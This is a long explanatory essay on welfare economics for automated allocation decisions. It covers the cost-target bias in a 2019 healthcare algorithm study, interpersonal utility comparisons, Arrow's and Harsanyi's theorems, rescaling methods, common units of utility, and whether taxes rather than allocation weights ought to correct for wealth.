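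The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target:

| What the model predicted | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

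Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The study's most quoted figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. It started with the original algorithm's top 3% and replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a working algorithm would have to predict. The 46.5% therefore indicates the size of the problem, and the near doubling in the models is a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

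The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. An index combining predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The company nevertheless called the study's conclusions misleading in a statement in Healthcare Finance News, saying it had meant the cost model to be one input among many, the most important being the doctor's own knowledge of the patient. The enrolment figures only weakly support this defence. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Their share would have been 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if the patients with the most predicted illnesses had been chosen.

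### Cost targets since 2019

In more recent work, *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have missed the problem and approved cost as a target, because cost is well measured and reliably predicts the use of care. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* explicitly links the problem to wealth, because medical spending reflects what people can afford and how well insured they are, so it can understate the needs of vulnerable groups.

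A designer can check for bias in a model's target before building the full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on the choice between three targets: total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness. A race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, only 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased of the three. A similar check for wealth would be harder, because hospital records usually include patients' race but not their income.

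American regulators have focused on the inputs to decision tools. A 2024 federal rule under the Affordable Care Act gave health organisations that receive federal money until May 2025 to start looking for tools that use race, sex, age or disability, and to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule also includes a general ban on discrimination through decision tools, but it does not ban cost as a target. The problem with the algorithm in the 2019 study came from its target, since race was not among its inputs.

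### Exaggeration, rating scales and close votes

Offers in money have one clear advantage over claims of need, because a person who has to pay has a reason not to exaggerate. If the clinic treats whoever reports the most pain, Ana loses nothing by reporting more than she feels.

The usual reply is to verify claims, but fines can make wealth matter again. Suppose the clinic checks one claim in ten and fines anyone it catches lying. Ana values the appointment at £500, so the fine has to exceed £4,500 to deter her from lying. For Ben, £1,800 would be enough. A fine of £4,500 is nearly a quarter of his income, and if the checks sometimes go wrong, he may stay away even when his claim is true. Sending liars to the back of the queue would treat the two more equally.

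Medical records and tests are harder to fake, but a count of diagnosed illnesses will miss whatever Ben has never seen a doctor about. Clinical formulas can also mislead. Laboratories in the United Kingdom used to adjust estimates of kidney function for ethnicity, and *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* notes that this could affect whether Black patients qualified for specialist care or a transplant.

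Life satisfaction scores depend on how people use the scale. If Ana always answers one point lower than Ben would in the same circumstances, the difference disappears when an analyst looks at changes in each person's score. Looking at changes doesn't solve the problem if Ben uses a narrower range of the scale, since the same improvement might move Ana from 5 to 7 and Ben only from 6 to 7. Averaging over many people helps if these habits are unrelated to income, but the average will also be wrong if poorer people have learned to expect less and report being satisfied with it.

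A different objection to votes is that they ignore how much people care. If 51 people would each gain one unit of utility from a new road and 49 would each lose ten, a majority would vote for it even though the losses are almost ten times the gains. Quadratic voting is one attempt to fix this. Equal votes also don't remove the influence of wealth. Dworkin pointed out in The New York Review of Books that the rich influence politics mainly by buying television time, not votes.

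Replacing money with another unit doesn't fix the Kaldor-Hicks test either. Lozada (2024), in *A Neoclassical Theory of Use Value and its application to Social Decision-Making*, valued apples in bananas, without money or prices, and found contradictions like those Scitovsky had noticed. In one example, applying the Kaldor test twice took everything from one person, and applying the Hicks test twice took almost everything from the other. A designer can avoid these contradictions by adding up the years of healthy life that people would actually live.

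Many real systems mix the measures. *For and against Equal Access to Health Care* (1981) defends equal access for people with equal needs, but allows small fees to discourage overuse as long as they don't keep poor people away. If η = 1, a £10 fee reduces Ben's utility five times as much as Ana's, so a fee proportional to income would be a fairer deterrent.

A clinic could also use need to decide who gets an appointment and bids to decide the time of day. Ana could then pay for a convenient hour but not for earlier treatment. This seems harmless if the hour is only a convenience, but if Ben can't leave work during the day and Ana outbids him for the evening slots, he may miss his appointment. The clinic's records will then show that he used less care.

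## Whether one person's gain can be compared with another's

Income weights and rankings by healthy years both rely on comparing one person's gain with another's. Kaldor and Hicks designed their test to avoid such comparisons, which Lionel Robbins attacked more effectively than any other economist. Robbins had taught Kaldor at the London School of Economics, where Hicks was a young colleague, according to Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*.

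### Robbins's argument

Most English economists of the time accepted a simple case for redistribution. The more income people have, the less they value an extra pound, so moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one raises total satisfaction, provided it doesn't reduce production. Arthur Pigou added in *The Economics of Welfare* that rich people get much of their satisfaction from being richer than others, and that they keep this satisfaction if all rich people's incomes fall together.

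Robbins (1932), in *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, objected that this argument moves from a claim about one person to a comparison between two. Even if Ana values her last pound less than her earlier ones, it doesn't follow that she values it less than Ben values his.

He supported this by asking how economists could settle a disagreement. If they disagree about whether Ana prefers bread to wine, they can ask her or watch what she buys. But if they disagree about whether she gets more satisfaction from her income than Ben gets from his, asking won't help, because each might claim to get more. Measuring something in their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction".

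Robbins imagined a visitor who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. People might call this hateful, but Robbins thought they could not prove it wrong. If Ana got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as Ben, the benefit would add 0.05 to her utility and only 0.01 to his, and weighting by income would favor the wrong person. Pigou had conceded that redistribution might not raise welfare if the rich were naturally better at getting satisfaction from money.

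Robbins was willing to assume for convenience that people are equally capable of satisfaction, and he didn't conclude that redistribution was wrong. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, his 1938 reply to Harrod, calls the practical implications of his differences with Harrod "very slender".

The economist John Harsanyi thought that Robbins and his followers had exaggerated the difficulty. In Harsanyi (2008), *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, he imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. He might guess wrong, but that wouldn't make the question meaningless. People differ in what they enjoy because of their genes, education and experience. Someone who knew the psychological laws behind these differences could work out each friend's utility from the same formula. Harsanyi admitted that nobody knows the formula, and that he might never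 be able to tell whether admirers of very obscure art really enjoyed it.

This answers the charge that comparisons are meaningless, but it doesn't supply the test that Robbins wanted. Ben's choices can confirm a prediction about what he prefers, but a prediction that he gains twice as much as Ana has to be checked some other way. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* draws on the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea that the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice could serve as a common unit. Researchers can try to measure such increases, but someone still has to decide that a barely noticeable improvement matters equally for everyone.

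Another reply is that adding up money to increase wellbeing also requires comparing people's gains. Suppose an allocator is meant to increase wellbeing and gives Ana the benefit because her offer of £500 is larger than Ben's offer of £200. Its choice is right only if an extra pound is worth at least 0.4 times as much to Ana as to Ben. If it always follows the larger offer, however small the gap, its designer has assumed that a pound is worth exactly the same to both.

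A Kaldor-Hicks analyst can avoid comparing one person's gain with another's by leaving the decision to a minister. An automated allocator usually has no minister, because it assigns the benefit according to the monetary total. Its designer could still defend the result by pointing to actual payment or consent, but defending it on the grounds that the total measures welfare involves comparing people's gains.

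### Ranking outcomes without comparisons

A designer who accepts Robbins's argument could give up on measuring gains and use only the order in which people rank the options. Suppose Ana, Ben and a third person, Cara, have to choose between a park, a library and a pool:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Library | Pool |
| Ben | Library | Pool | Park |
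| Cara | Pool | Park | Library |

Two of the three people prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the park. Each option therefore loses a majority vote to another, and majority voting can't determine which is best.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. If there are at least three options, no method that uses only people's rankings can meet all these conditions:

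- It produces a consistent ranking of the options, whatever the people's own rankings are.
- It ranks one option above another whenever everybody does.
- It ranks any two options by looking only at how people rank those two.
- It has no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.

Ranking options by their totals in money doesn't avoid the limits set by Arrow's theorem. Scitovsky found that Kaldor's test can rank each of two plans above the other, so its rankings can be inconsistent. Adding up offers also violates the third condition, because what a person offers for an option depends on how they compare it with other things the money could buy.

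Knowing how strongly each person feels doesn't help either, if the measurements can't be compared between people. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when each person's preferences are measured on a separate scale. A designer might know that Ana's preference for the park over the library is twice as strong as her preference for the library over the pool, but not know how strong either is compared with Ben's preferences.

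### Comparing levels and comparing gains

Sen also pointed out that comparing how well off people are is different from comparing how much they would gain, and that someone might be able to make one comparison without the other. For example, we might know that Ben is worse off than Ana without knowing whether a benefit would do him more good than it would do her.

| What the designer can compare | Example | What this permits |
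|---|---|---|
| Levels of wellbeing | Ben is worse off than Ana | Putting the worst-off person first |
| Gains in wellbeing | Ben would gain 0.01 and Ana 0.005 | Adding up everyone's gains |
| Levels and gains | Ben is worse off, and would gain twice as much | Adding up gains with extra priority for people who are badly off |

The philosopher John Rawls's rule of judging a society by its worst-off members only requires comparing people's levels of utility, at least when utility is used to decide who is worst off. To set income weights that correct for the value of a pound, we only need to compare how much utility people gain from it. These comparisons can give different results, because the happier of two people could still gain more from an extra pound.

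Harsanyi adds that anyone who can measure the gains within each person's life can use comparisons of how well off people are to compare their gains. Suppose Ana at 3 on her own scale is as well off as Ben at 10 on his, and Ana at 5 is as well off as Ben at 14. Her gain of 2 points then equals his gain of 4, so one of her points is worth two of his. Matching their levels at two places is enough to convert every gain from one scale to the other.

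### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi published an argument for adding up utilities that starts with people's preferences between gambles. It uses a method John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s for measuring utility. A person's worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. If Ben is indifferent between a middling option and a gamble with a 20% chance of his best option and an 80% chance of his worst, the middling option scores 0.2.

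Harsanyi made three assumptions. Each person ranks gambles by their average score, which economists call expected utility. The overall ranking, which says what is better for everyone taken together, also works by expected utility. And if one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, it ranks at least as high overall, and higher if it is better for somebody. From these he proved that the overall value of an outcome must be a weighted sum:

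W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why with a comparison of two gambles. In a version with Ana and Ben, each wants a different benefit, and an official tosses a coin in one of two ways:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared toss | Both get their benefit | Neither does |
| Split toss | Only Ana gets hers | Only Ben gets his |

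Both people have a 50% chance either way, so neither minds which toss the official uses. The overall ranking must therefore treat the tosses as equally good. Since it ranks gambles by their average value, the value of both getting a benefit plus the value of neither getting one must equal the value of only Ana getting hers plus the value of only Ben getting his. If the value of neither getting one is set at zero, the value of both getting one is the sum of the other two. When only Ana's outcome varies, the overall ranking must match her own, so the value it gives her outcome is her utility multiplied by some fixed weight.

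People who care about equality may reject the step that treats the two tosses as equally good, because the split toss always leaves one person ahead of the other and the shared toss never does. Greaves acknowledges in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to deny Harsanyi's third assumption.

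Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. If Ana's scale ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, dividing her weight by ten would leave every ranking the same. A formula that counted her utility five times as much as Ben's would also satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. An unweighted total in pounds is close to such a formula when benefits are small, since it multiplies each person's utility gain by y^η. The theorem therefore supports adding up utilities but is compatible with wealth weighting. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts that the theorem establishes only a weighted sum.

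According to Nebel, the philosopher John Broome sees the weights differently. He thinks that when people judge that a benefit to Ben counts for more than a benefit to Ana, they are already deciding how the two gains compare. On this view, the theorem shows how such judgments must fit together, but people still have to make them.

Harsanyi had tried another route to equal weights in 1953. He asked what an impartial observer would choose if they had an equal chance of becoming each member of society, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. An observer who maximizes expected utility will choose the outcome with the highest average utility, which gives everyone the same weight. But to do this, the observer must compare life as Ana with life as Ben on one scale. An observer who thinks Ana feels everything ten times as intensely as Ben does will choose differently from one who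 doesn't.

Rawls imagined people in a similar state of ignorance and argued that they would protect the worst position instead of maximizing the average. In *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980) compared Harsanyi's two arguments with a third of his. They found that with complete information about welfare, each argument led to a different ranking, none of them the classical utilitarian one.

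### Whether choices about risk reveal wellbeing

Sen raised a more basic objection in 1976, and the economist John Weymark later made it precise. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, and nothing in his theorem shows that they measure how well people's lives go.

Suppose Ben is indifferent between a middling option and a coin toss between his best and worst options, so the middling option scores 0.5. It may give him half the wellbeing of his best option, or it may give him only a quarter and he accepts it because he dislikes taking risks. His choices fit both explanations, because squaring all his scores turns 0.5 into 0.25 without changing how he ranks his options and gambles. If the second explanation is true, adding up Harsanyi's utilities doesn't give total wellbeing.

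The objection affects which evidence should be used to set η. Groom and Maddison estimated η at 2.2 from British insurance and 1.3 from life satisfaction. On Harsanyi's view, insurance choices are the right kind of evidence. If Sen is right, part of the difference between the two estimates could be due to dislike of risk. When Ana offers £2,000 and Ben offers £200, the ranking changes at an η of 1.43, so Ben gets the benefit if η is 2.2 and Ana gets it if η is 1.3.

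Greaves replies that Sen and Weymark assume too definite an idea of wellbeing. Before decision theory, she argues, nobody had settled what it meant for one improvement to be exactly twice as large as another. Harsanyi was therefore giving a vague word a precise meaning, not confusing his utilities with something else, and she calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Her argument is a good defence of Harsanyi's right to use his scale, but a weaker reason for a designer to adopt it, since a life satisfaction survey also gives the word a precise meaning and can lead to a different decision.

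### Putting everyone on the same scale

Several methods fix the scale by rule, so that nobody has to judge how much each person feels. Relative utilitarianism gives everyone the same range by setting each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1 before adding the scores. In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) derive it from Harsanyi's assumptions, a technical condition and one further principle. The principle is that two gambles are equally good if two people disagree about which is better, their preferences are equally strong on their 0–1 scales, and everyone else is indifferent. Karni and Weymark call their use of these scales a normative judgment, and accept that it treats people as having the same capacity for wellbeing even if their capacities differ.

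A second method gives everyone's scores the same variance, which is the average squared distance between a person's scores and their mean. Variance depends on every option, whereas the range depends only on the best and the worst.

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies people's gains over a baseline. Multiplying all of Ana's gains by ten would make every product ten times as large and leave the ranking unchanged. The method therefore needs a baseline for each person but no common unit. Multiplying gains is equivalent to adding their logarithms, a rule that engineers call proportional fairness. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites its use for sharing Internet capacity and applies it to solar generators on an overloaded grid, where it never cuts any generator off completely.

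These methods can choose differently even with two people and three options. Suppose an allocator must place a new clinic near Ana, near Ben or halfway between them. Ana scores the halfway site 0.5, but Ben scores it only 0.2 because he would have to take two slow buses to reach it.

| Site | Ana's score | Ben's score | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal variance | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
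| Near Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.45 | 0 |
| Near Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.31 | 0 |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.69 | 0.1 |

Scaling each person's utilities to the same range leaves the site near Ana tied with the one near Ben. Scaling them to the same variance ranks the site near Ana first. Maximizing the Nash product, with each person's worst site as the baseline, leads to the halfway site.

To equalize the variance, the allocator divides each person's scores by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which is 0.408 for Ana and 0.432 for Ben. Ana's scores vary less because her score for the halfway site is exactly in the middle of her range. The division therefore raises her scores more, but it is hard to see why this should entitle her to the clinic.

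The halfway site has the highest Nash product because either of the other two sites would leave somebody with no gain. But a coin toss between those two would give Ana and Ben an average score of 0.5 each, which is as good for her as the halfway site and much better for him. If the allocator could toss a coin, the toss would have the highest Nash product, 0.25.

All three methods remove wealth weighting from small benefits. Ana's offers are her utility gains multiplied by y^η, which is the same for everything she bids on, so rescaling her offers or comparing products cancels it. The designer doesn't need to know anyone's income or choose η. But the methods also ignore how much each person has at stake. If Ben needs the clinic for dialysis and Ana wants it for an annual check-up, both their scales still run from 0 to 1. In the original example, where the only options are to give Ana her benefit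 or Ben his, all three methods produce a tie even if he would gain twice as much. A similar problem arises in value learners, whose reward models usually set their scale by how consistently people choose rather than how much they gain.

Rescaling can also let an irrelevant option change the result, which breaks Arrow's third condition. Hall and colleagues show this with an example that uses costs, so lower figures are better. Plan X costs two people 2 and 4, plan Y costs them 4 and 2, and plan Z costs them 3 each. Both people's costs have a range of 2, so X and Y tie. If the costs of Z change to 1 and 8, the ranges become 3 and 6, and X beats Y by 1.33 to 1.67, although X and Y have not changed. A developer who wanted X could get it by adding a version of Z that would not itself be chosen. The Nash product has the same weakness if its baseline is each person's worst option.

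### A common unit of utility

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, offer a way to tell whether a set of scales is consistent. They look for a change to the world that anyone could describe without knowing people's preferences, such as adding £1 to everybody's income. The change is a common unit if t units of it raise every person's utility by exactly t, whatever the starting point:

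uᵢ(x with t units added) = uᵢ(x) + t, for every person i and outcome x.

Suppose Ana and Ben each care only about their own income. If their utilities are their incomes in pounds, adding £1 to both incomes raises both utilities by 1, so the pound is a common unit. If their utilities are the logarithms of their incomes, an extra £1 raises Ben's utility about five times as much as Ana's, so the pound is not a common unit. A given percentage increase in income can be used instead, because it adds the same amount to both utilities.

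Both scales pass the test, but they give different results. Ana's £500 is more than Ben's £200, but his 1% of income is more than her 0.5%. Caradonna and Raines accept that when several units are possible, a planner needs other economic or moral reasons to choose between them.

Some scales have no common unit. Caradonna and Raines prove that, apart from a technical condition, a common unit exists exactly when every outcome allows some small change that would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. Each person's utility has a gradient, which is how fast it rises as each feature of the outcome changes. The condition is equivalent to saying that, at every outcome, no set of multipliers adding up to 1 makes the multiplied gradients add up to zero.

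A planner who knows only people's preferences can choose scales that make their gains comparable only if there is a unit that everyone wants more of, and adding the same amount of it to two outcomes never changes how anyone ranks them. No such unit exists if every change that helps Ana harms Ben. In the clinic example, a common unit is possible because they could both gain if the allocator made the halfway site less likely and each of the other sites more likely. If Ben had scored the halfway site 0.5, their interests would have been exactly opposed and no common unit would exist.

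Once there is a common unit, the case for adding up people's gains is strong. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner must rank outcomes by the sum of utilities if the planner meets conditions like Arrow's, treats everyone alike, and compares people's gains in utility but not their levels. This avoids Arrow's impossibility because the planner knows more than how each person ranks the outcomes.

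They then apply the idea to gambles over money prizes, where everyone agrees which prize is best and which is worst. Three familiar methods turn out to be the same method with different units:

| Method | The common unit |
|---|---|
| Harsanyi's weighted sum | A fixed shift of probability between prizes that everyone would welcome |
| Relative utilitarianism | A fixed shift of probability from the lowest prize to the highest |
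| Nash product | An equal percentage rise in the probability of every prize except the lowest |

Moving one percentage point of probability from the lowest prize to the highest raises everyone's 0–1 score by 0.01, which is why using that shift as the unit gives relative utilitarianism. Raising the probability of every better prize by 1% raises each person's gain over the lowest prize by 1%, which adds the same amount to the logarithm of that gain for everyone. Adding up these logarithms gives the Nash ranking. Harsanyi's weights are undetermined because everyone would welcome many different shifts of probability, and each shift gives its own weights.

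When people's preferences are varied enough, the only possible units are these and mixtures of them. This gives Harsanyi a new answer to Sen and Weymark. Squaring everyone's scores would preserve each person's preferences, but in such a group the squared scores would have no common unit, so a planner who added them up could not say what the total measured.

Money can fail the test too. Economists often measure how well off people are by money-metric utility, the income a person would need at fixed reference prices to be as well off as they are now. Caradonna and Raines use it to compare two taxes on three households. The households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their income on the first of two goods. One tax raises the price of the first good, the other raises the price of the second, and both raise the same revenue to a first approximation. The reference prices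 make the first good twice as expensive as the second, although their actual prices are equal.

| | Tax on the first good | Tax on the second good | Better tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss in a common unit | 0.65 | 0.88 | First good |
| Total loss in money-metric utility | 1.55 | 1.31 | Second good |

The common unit in this example is an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes, so a 1% loss counts the same for rich and poor, as it does with income weights at η = 1. The tax on the first good does better on this measure because it falls mostly on the richest household.

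The money total depends on the reference prices. At the prices people pay, the two taxes cost the households the same amount in total. If the reference prices made the second good twice as expensive, the losses would be 1.21 and 1.44, and the tax on the first good would have the smaller total loss. Caradonna and Raines prove that the money-metric utilities in their example have no common unit, and they call the total incoherent. An analyst who wants to use it therefore has to defend the reference prices on other grounds.

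Caradonna and Raines don't claim that their scales show what people feel. A common unit lets a planner add certain numbers consistently, but Ana might still enjoy life far more or far less than her number indicates. Even Robbins's visitor could pass the test. If people care only about their own incomes, he could count his caste's percentage gains ten times as heavily as other people's, and choose as his unit a change that raises his caste's incomes by about 0.1% and everyone else's by 1%. His arithmetic would be consistent, so his critics would have to object to his values.

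## Whether taxes should correct for wealth instead

Many defenders of unweighted totals would leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. Harberger's case for this depended on how much money a transfer would lose. *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives a more general argument, which holds no matter how much taxes discourage work.

### Replacing the weights with a tax

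High taxes reduce the reward for earning, so a government that wants more redistribution may hesitate to raise them further. Kaplow and Shavell argue that rules favouring poorer people also reduce this reward, so using them instead of higher taxes doesn't avoid the problem. In their example, high earners pay 30% in income tax and lose another 1% of their income through an inefficient legal rule that helps the poor, so they keep 69 cents of each extra dollar. If the government scrapped the rule and raised the tax to 31%, they would still keep 69 cents and would work just as much. The poor would receive the same amount, without the waste caused by the rule.

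An allocator with income weights is a rule of this kind. Suppose it serves many pairs of people like Ana and Ben, and gives every benefit to the poorer person. Weisbach (2024), in *Redistribution with Political Constraints*, divides the argument into three steps, which here would go as follows:

1. The allocator drops the weights and goes by the higher offer. Each Ana gains a benefit worth £500 to her, and each Ben loses one worth £200 to him.
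2. The government raises the tax on Ana's income by £500 and cuts the tax on Ben's by £200. Everyone is as well off as they were under the weights, and the government has £300 left over from each pair.
3. The government shares out the £300, and everyone gains £150.

Nobody has a new reason to earn less. Under the weights, someone who moved up from Ben's income to Ana's would lose a benefit worth £200. After step two, they would lose a £200 tax cut instead, and the £500 tax at Ana's income would cancel out the £500 benefit.

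Kaplow and Shavell give a larger example, in which courts set higher damages for rich people who cause accidents. Compared with an efficient rule, this costs the richest people $1,000 each and gives the poorest $500 each, but it wastes $250 per person because the rich take too much care and the poor too little. Replacing it with the efficient rule and a steeper income tax leaves everyone equally well off and raises revenue from $8,000 to $8,250 per person.

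The argument assumes that a tax can reach the people who lose. But an income tax treats everyone on £20,000 alike, and some of them may have wanted the benefit much more than Ben did. The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico argued that legal rules could help people who are badly off in ways a tax office can't see, such as being accident-prone. Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?*, accepted this but pointed out that those people may be rich. Lowering damages for clumsy yacht owners would help them at the expense of the poorer fishermen whose boats they hit. Where a disadvantage is visible, as blindness is, Kaplow and Shavell would help people directly through the tax system. Sanchirico's point therefore gives an allocator a reason to look at hidden needs, but not to give extra weight to everyone with a low income.

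They also accept that a rule can help if it makes leisure less attractive. Higher damages for yacht accidents might lead rich owners to sail less and work more, which would partly offset income tax's tendency to discourage work. But the same reasoning could favour leniency towards private jets, because they save their owners time.

### Whether the transfer would happen

If the government stops after step one, Ana gains £500 and Ben loses £200. The legal scholars Lee Fennell and Richard McAdams argue that tax changes take so much political effort that they won't keep up with changes in other rules. They note that American inequality after taxes and transfers has grown since 1974.

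Weisbach replies that taxes need to respond only to the combined effect of many rules, not to each one. Congress passed 62 major income tax laws between 1980 and 2019, and its members almost always see tables showing how a tax bill would affect different income groups. Estimates by Gerald Auten and David Splinter suggest that the system did a lot to soften the growth of inequality:

| Growth in real income per person, 1979–2014 | Before taxes and transfers | After taxes and transfers |
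|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 26.9% | 59.3% |
| Top 1% | 157.1% | 104.6% |

The gap still widened after taxes. Weisbach accepts that nobody can tell how much of the redistribution was a response to legal rules and how much to other causes of inequality, such as new technology. This evidence is also hard to apply to Ben. Income tables would show a fall in his wages but probably not the loss of a clinic appointment or a local park, so Congress could respond to every change in measured income and still miss those losses.

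Studies of particular decisions have had mixed results. Liscow's *Is Efficiency Biased?* cites one on American court orders for more school funding, which mostly helped the poor. States had not offset the gains through taxes or other spending even decades later. After court orders for more prison spending, however, states appear to have cut programmes for people on low incomes.

### Rules that favour the rich every time

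Without transfers, it matters a great deal if the same people keep losing. Liscow imagines a city that can build parks for $1 million each. Residents of a rich neighbourhood would pay $2 million for a park and residents of a poor one would pay $500,000, although a park would benefit both groups equally. If the city compares these unweighted amounts with the cost, it builds only in the rich neighbourhood.

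Not every such rule has this bias. Suppose a factory's smoke forces a laundromat to buy a $10,000 air purifier, and the factory could prevent the smoke for $5,000. The efficient rule requires the factory to prevent it whether the laundromat's owner is rich or poor, because avoiding a $10,000 cost is worth $10,000 to either. Liscow thinks the gains and losses from rules about profits could plausibly even out over time, as Hicks hoped. They are less likely to even out for parks or for clean air at home, where richer people offer more. An allocator that sells computing time to businesses resembles the laundromat case, at least if poorer owners can borrow, and one that assigns clinic appointments resembles the park case.

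Choi (2023), in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*, objects that it makes little sense to call a policy biased if it serves the rich and the rich pay for it. That is a good reply if a rich neighbourhood pays for its own park, but Liscow assumes that it doesn't, or at least that its taxes don't rise in proportion to what it gets.

Liscow (2022), in *Redistribution For Realists*, adds that voters resist redistribution through taxes, the method that economists recommend. Many people think they deserve what they earn before tax, but they will accept redistribution through transport, food or housing. Liscow estimates that the American tax code does only about a ninth of the redistribution it would have to do if it were the only tool. Federal guidance values an hour saved at $25 for bus riders and $63 for air travellers. In theory, the government could spend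 more on airports and tax air travellers to compensate bus riders, but Liscow doubts that voters would allow it.

The evidence about voters is uneven. Weisbach objects that one survey Liscow relies on seems to have asked people whether the economy favours powerful interests, not whether they want more equality. *Why Is So Much Redistribution In-Kind and Not in Cash?* (Liscow and Pershing, 2022) tested attitudes more directly with a survey experiment, in which people overwhelmingly preferred giving a bundle of necessities to giving cash, largely for paternalistic reasons. This suggests that voters would rather give Ben a clinic appointment than £200, but not that they want his offers to count for more whatever he is bidding on.

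Liscow proposes that policymakers redistribute a little in many areas, which he calls "a thousand points of equity". Small departures from efficiency tend to waste little, since the first projects to move from rich to poor people are those for which the two groups' offers are nearly equal. Weisbach warns that a government that can use legal rules to favour the poor can also use them to favour the rich. Suppose one government adopts rules that move £100 to poorer people and waste £30, and the next adopts different rules that move £90 back and waste another £30. Together they have moved a net £10 to poorer people and wasted £60. The waste builds up only if the second government adds new rules instead of repealing the old ones, but governments often find adding easier.

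### Turning the cost of taxes into weights

Kaplow and Shavell's three steps don't discourage work any further, because the weights they remove were already discouraging it. Some rules help poorer people without discouraging work. Hemel (2024), in *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss*, gives the example of a minimum distance between rows of airline seats. Taller people gain from the legroom and also earn more on average, so a smaller minimum would tend to favour poorer people. It would not give anyone a reason to earn less, because earning less doesn't change a person's height. If the government kept the larger minimum and compensated lower earners through the tax system, it would create such a reason.

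Hendren (2019), in *Efficient Welfare Weights*, turns this cost into a set of weights. The weight on a person's dollars is what it would cost the government to deliver $1 to people on that income, y, by changing taxes:

g(y) = 1 + FE(y).

The 1 is the dollar itself. FE(y) is the revenue the government loses because people change how much they earn, and it is negative if they end up paying more tax. It has three parts. Some people start or stop working, some work less because the tax cut has made them richer, and some move their earnings towards the income that gets the tax cut. The third part is

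−ε × τ ÷ (1 − τ) × α(y).

Here τ is the marginal tax rate, and ε is the percentage by which people's earnings rise when they keep 1% more of each extra dollar. The last term, α(y), depends on how quickly the number of people falls as income rises. At high incomes the number falls quickly, so a tax cut draws more people up from just below, who then pay more tax, than down from just above, who then pay less. With ε at 0.3, α at 1.5 and a marginal tax rate of 44%, this part comes to about −0.35, so a $1 tax cut costs the government about 65 cents.

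Hendren combined 2012 American tax returns with published estimates of how people respond to taxes. The weight was about 0.65 at the top of the income distribution and about 1.15 at the bottom, where extra wage subsidies lead people to adjust their earnings to collect more. Taking $1 from the richest people would therefore get about 57 cents to the poorest, whose dollars count 1.77 times as much. Across his calibrations, the poor get 1.5 to 2 times the weight of the rich.

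Even the full ratio of 1.77 would raise Ben's £200 only to £354, so Ana would still get the benefit. For two people whose incomes differ fivefold, weights based on η would give the same ratio only if η were about 0.35, far below the British estimates. Unlike weights based on η, Hendren's measure how expensive it is to get a pound to Ben by other means, not how much good it does him. If Ben had offered £300, he would come first, because taxing Ana by £500 would deliver only about £280 to him.

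This lets Hendren avoid comparing wellbeing, as Kaldor and Hicks wanted to, while using transfers that a government could actually make. But he accepts that wellbeing has to be compared after all if the government doesn't make the transfers. The weights are accurate only for small changes, and they give less definite answers when people on the same income value a benefit differently. They also don't carry over from one country to another. According to some research, top tax rates in France are so high that cutting them would almost pay for itself, which would give the richest people there a weight close to zero.

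Hemel would keep weights based on η but subtract the cost of discouraging people from earning more. The income weights in the 2023 Circular A-4 left this cost out. Suppose a regulation gives people £1 less in net benefits for every extra £100 they earn, which works like an extra 1% tax. If Ana's marginal tax rate is 40%, she now keeps 59p of an extra pound instead of 60p, a fall of 1.7%. If her earnings fall by 0.3% for each 1% fall in the share she keeps, she earns 0.5% less, or £500, and the government loses £200 in tax.

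The analyst then has to decide who bears the £200. With η = 1 and a reference income of £50,000, it counts as £100 if Ana bears it all, £500 if Ben does and £300 if they share it equally. Hemel uses equal shares as an illustration, but a government might raise the money differently, and the choice could determine whether the regulation passes.

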